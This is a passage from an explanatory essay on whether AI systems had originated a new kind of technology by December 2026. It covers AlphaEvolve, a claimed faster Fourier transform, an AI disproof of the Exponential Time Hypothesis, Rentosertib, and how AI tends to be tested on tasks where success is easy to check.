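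AI can also practise where its answers are easy to check. AlphaEvolve improves a program by running thousands of versions, and developers can train a model on proofs that a computer has marked right or wrong. Nobody can train a model on thousands of clinical trials in the same way. This fits Reed's view that AI will do best where it can practise. But practice in mathematics may also improve general reasoning, which would help in chemistry or engineering. None of the experiments described here has measured by how much.

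Even a correct mathematical result may do little for technology. According to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), the disproof is not expected to speed up computers. In November OpenAI also claimed a faster version of the Fourier transform, a calculation used in mobile phones, medical scanners and radar. The number of steps would grow as n√(log n) instead of n log n. For a million data points, that is about 4.5 times fewer steps if everything else is equal. The new method could still be slower in practice if each step takes more work, and engineers will have to build it to find out.

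### No clear case of a new kind of technology

As of early December 2026, no AI seems to have originated a new kind of working technology. AlphaEvolve improved programs and a circuit that people had designed. Rentosertib is a new molecule, but it works by blocking a protein, as other drugs do. Anthropic's enzyme system has no known use yet. The most surprising claims in mathematics are about what computers could do in principle.

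Companies could be keeping an invention secret, and the systems that produced most of these results are only months old. It can also take years before anyone recognises a discovery as the start of a new technology. CRISPR took 25 years to become a tool, so an equally important discovery in 2026 might look no more impressive today than Anthropic's enzyme.

AI developers have also mostly chosen tasks where success is easy to define. People gave AlphaEvolve a program for scoring its attempts, gave Astra a precise conjecture and asked MatterGen for a particular stiffness. Nobody could have written a program to score laser designs before someone thought of the laser. An AI that invented a new kind of technology would probably have to choose its own goal and judge early, unreliable results, and these tasks hardly test those abilities.
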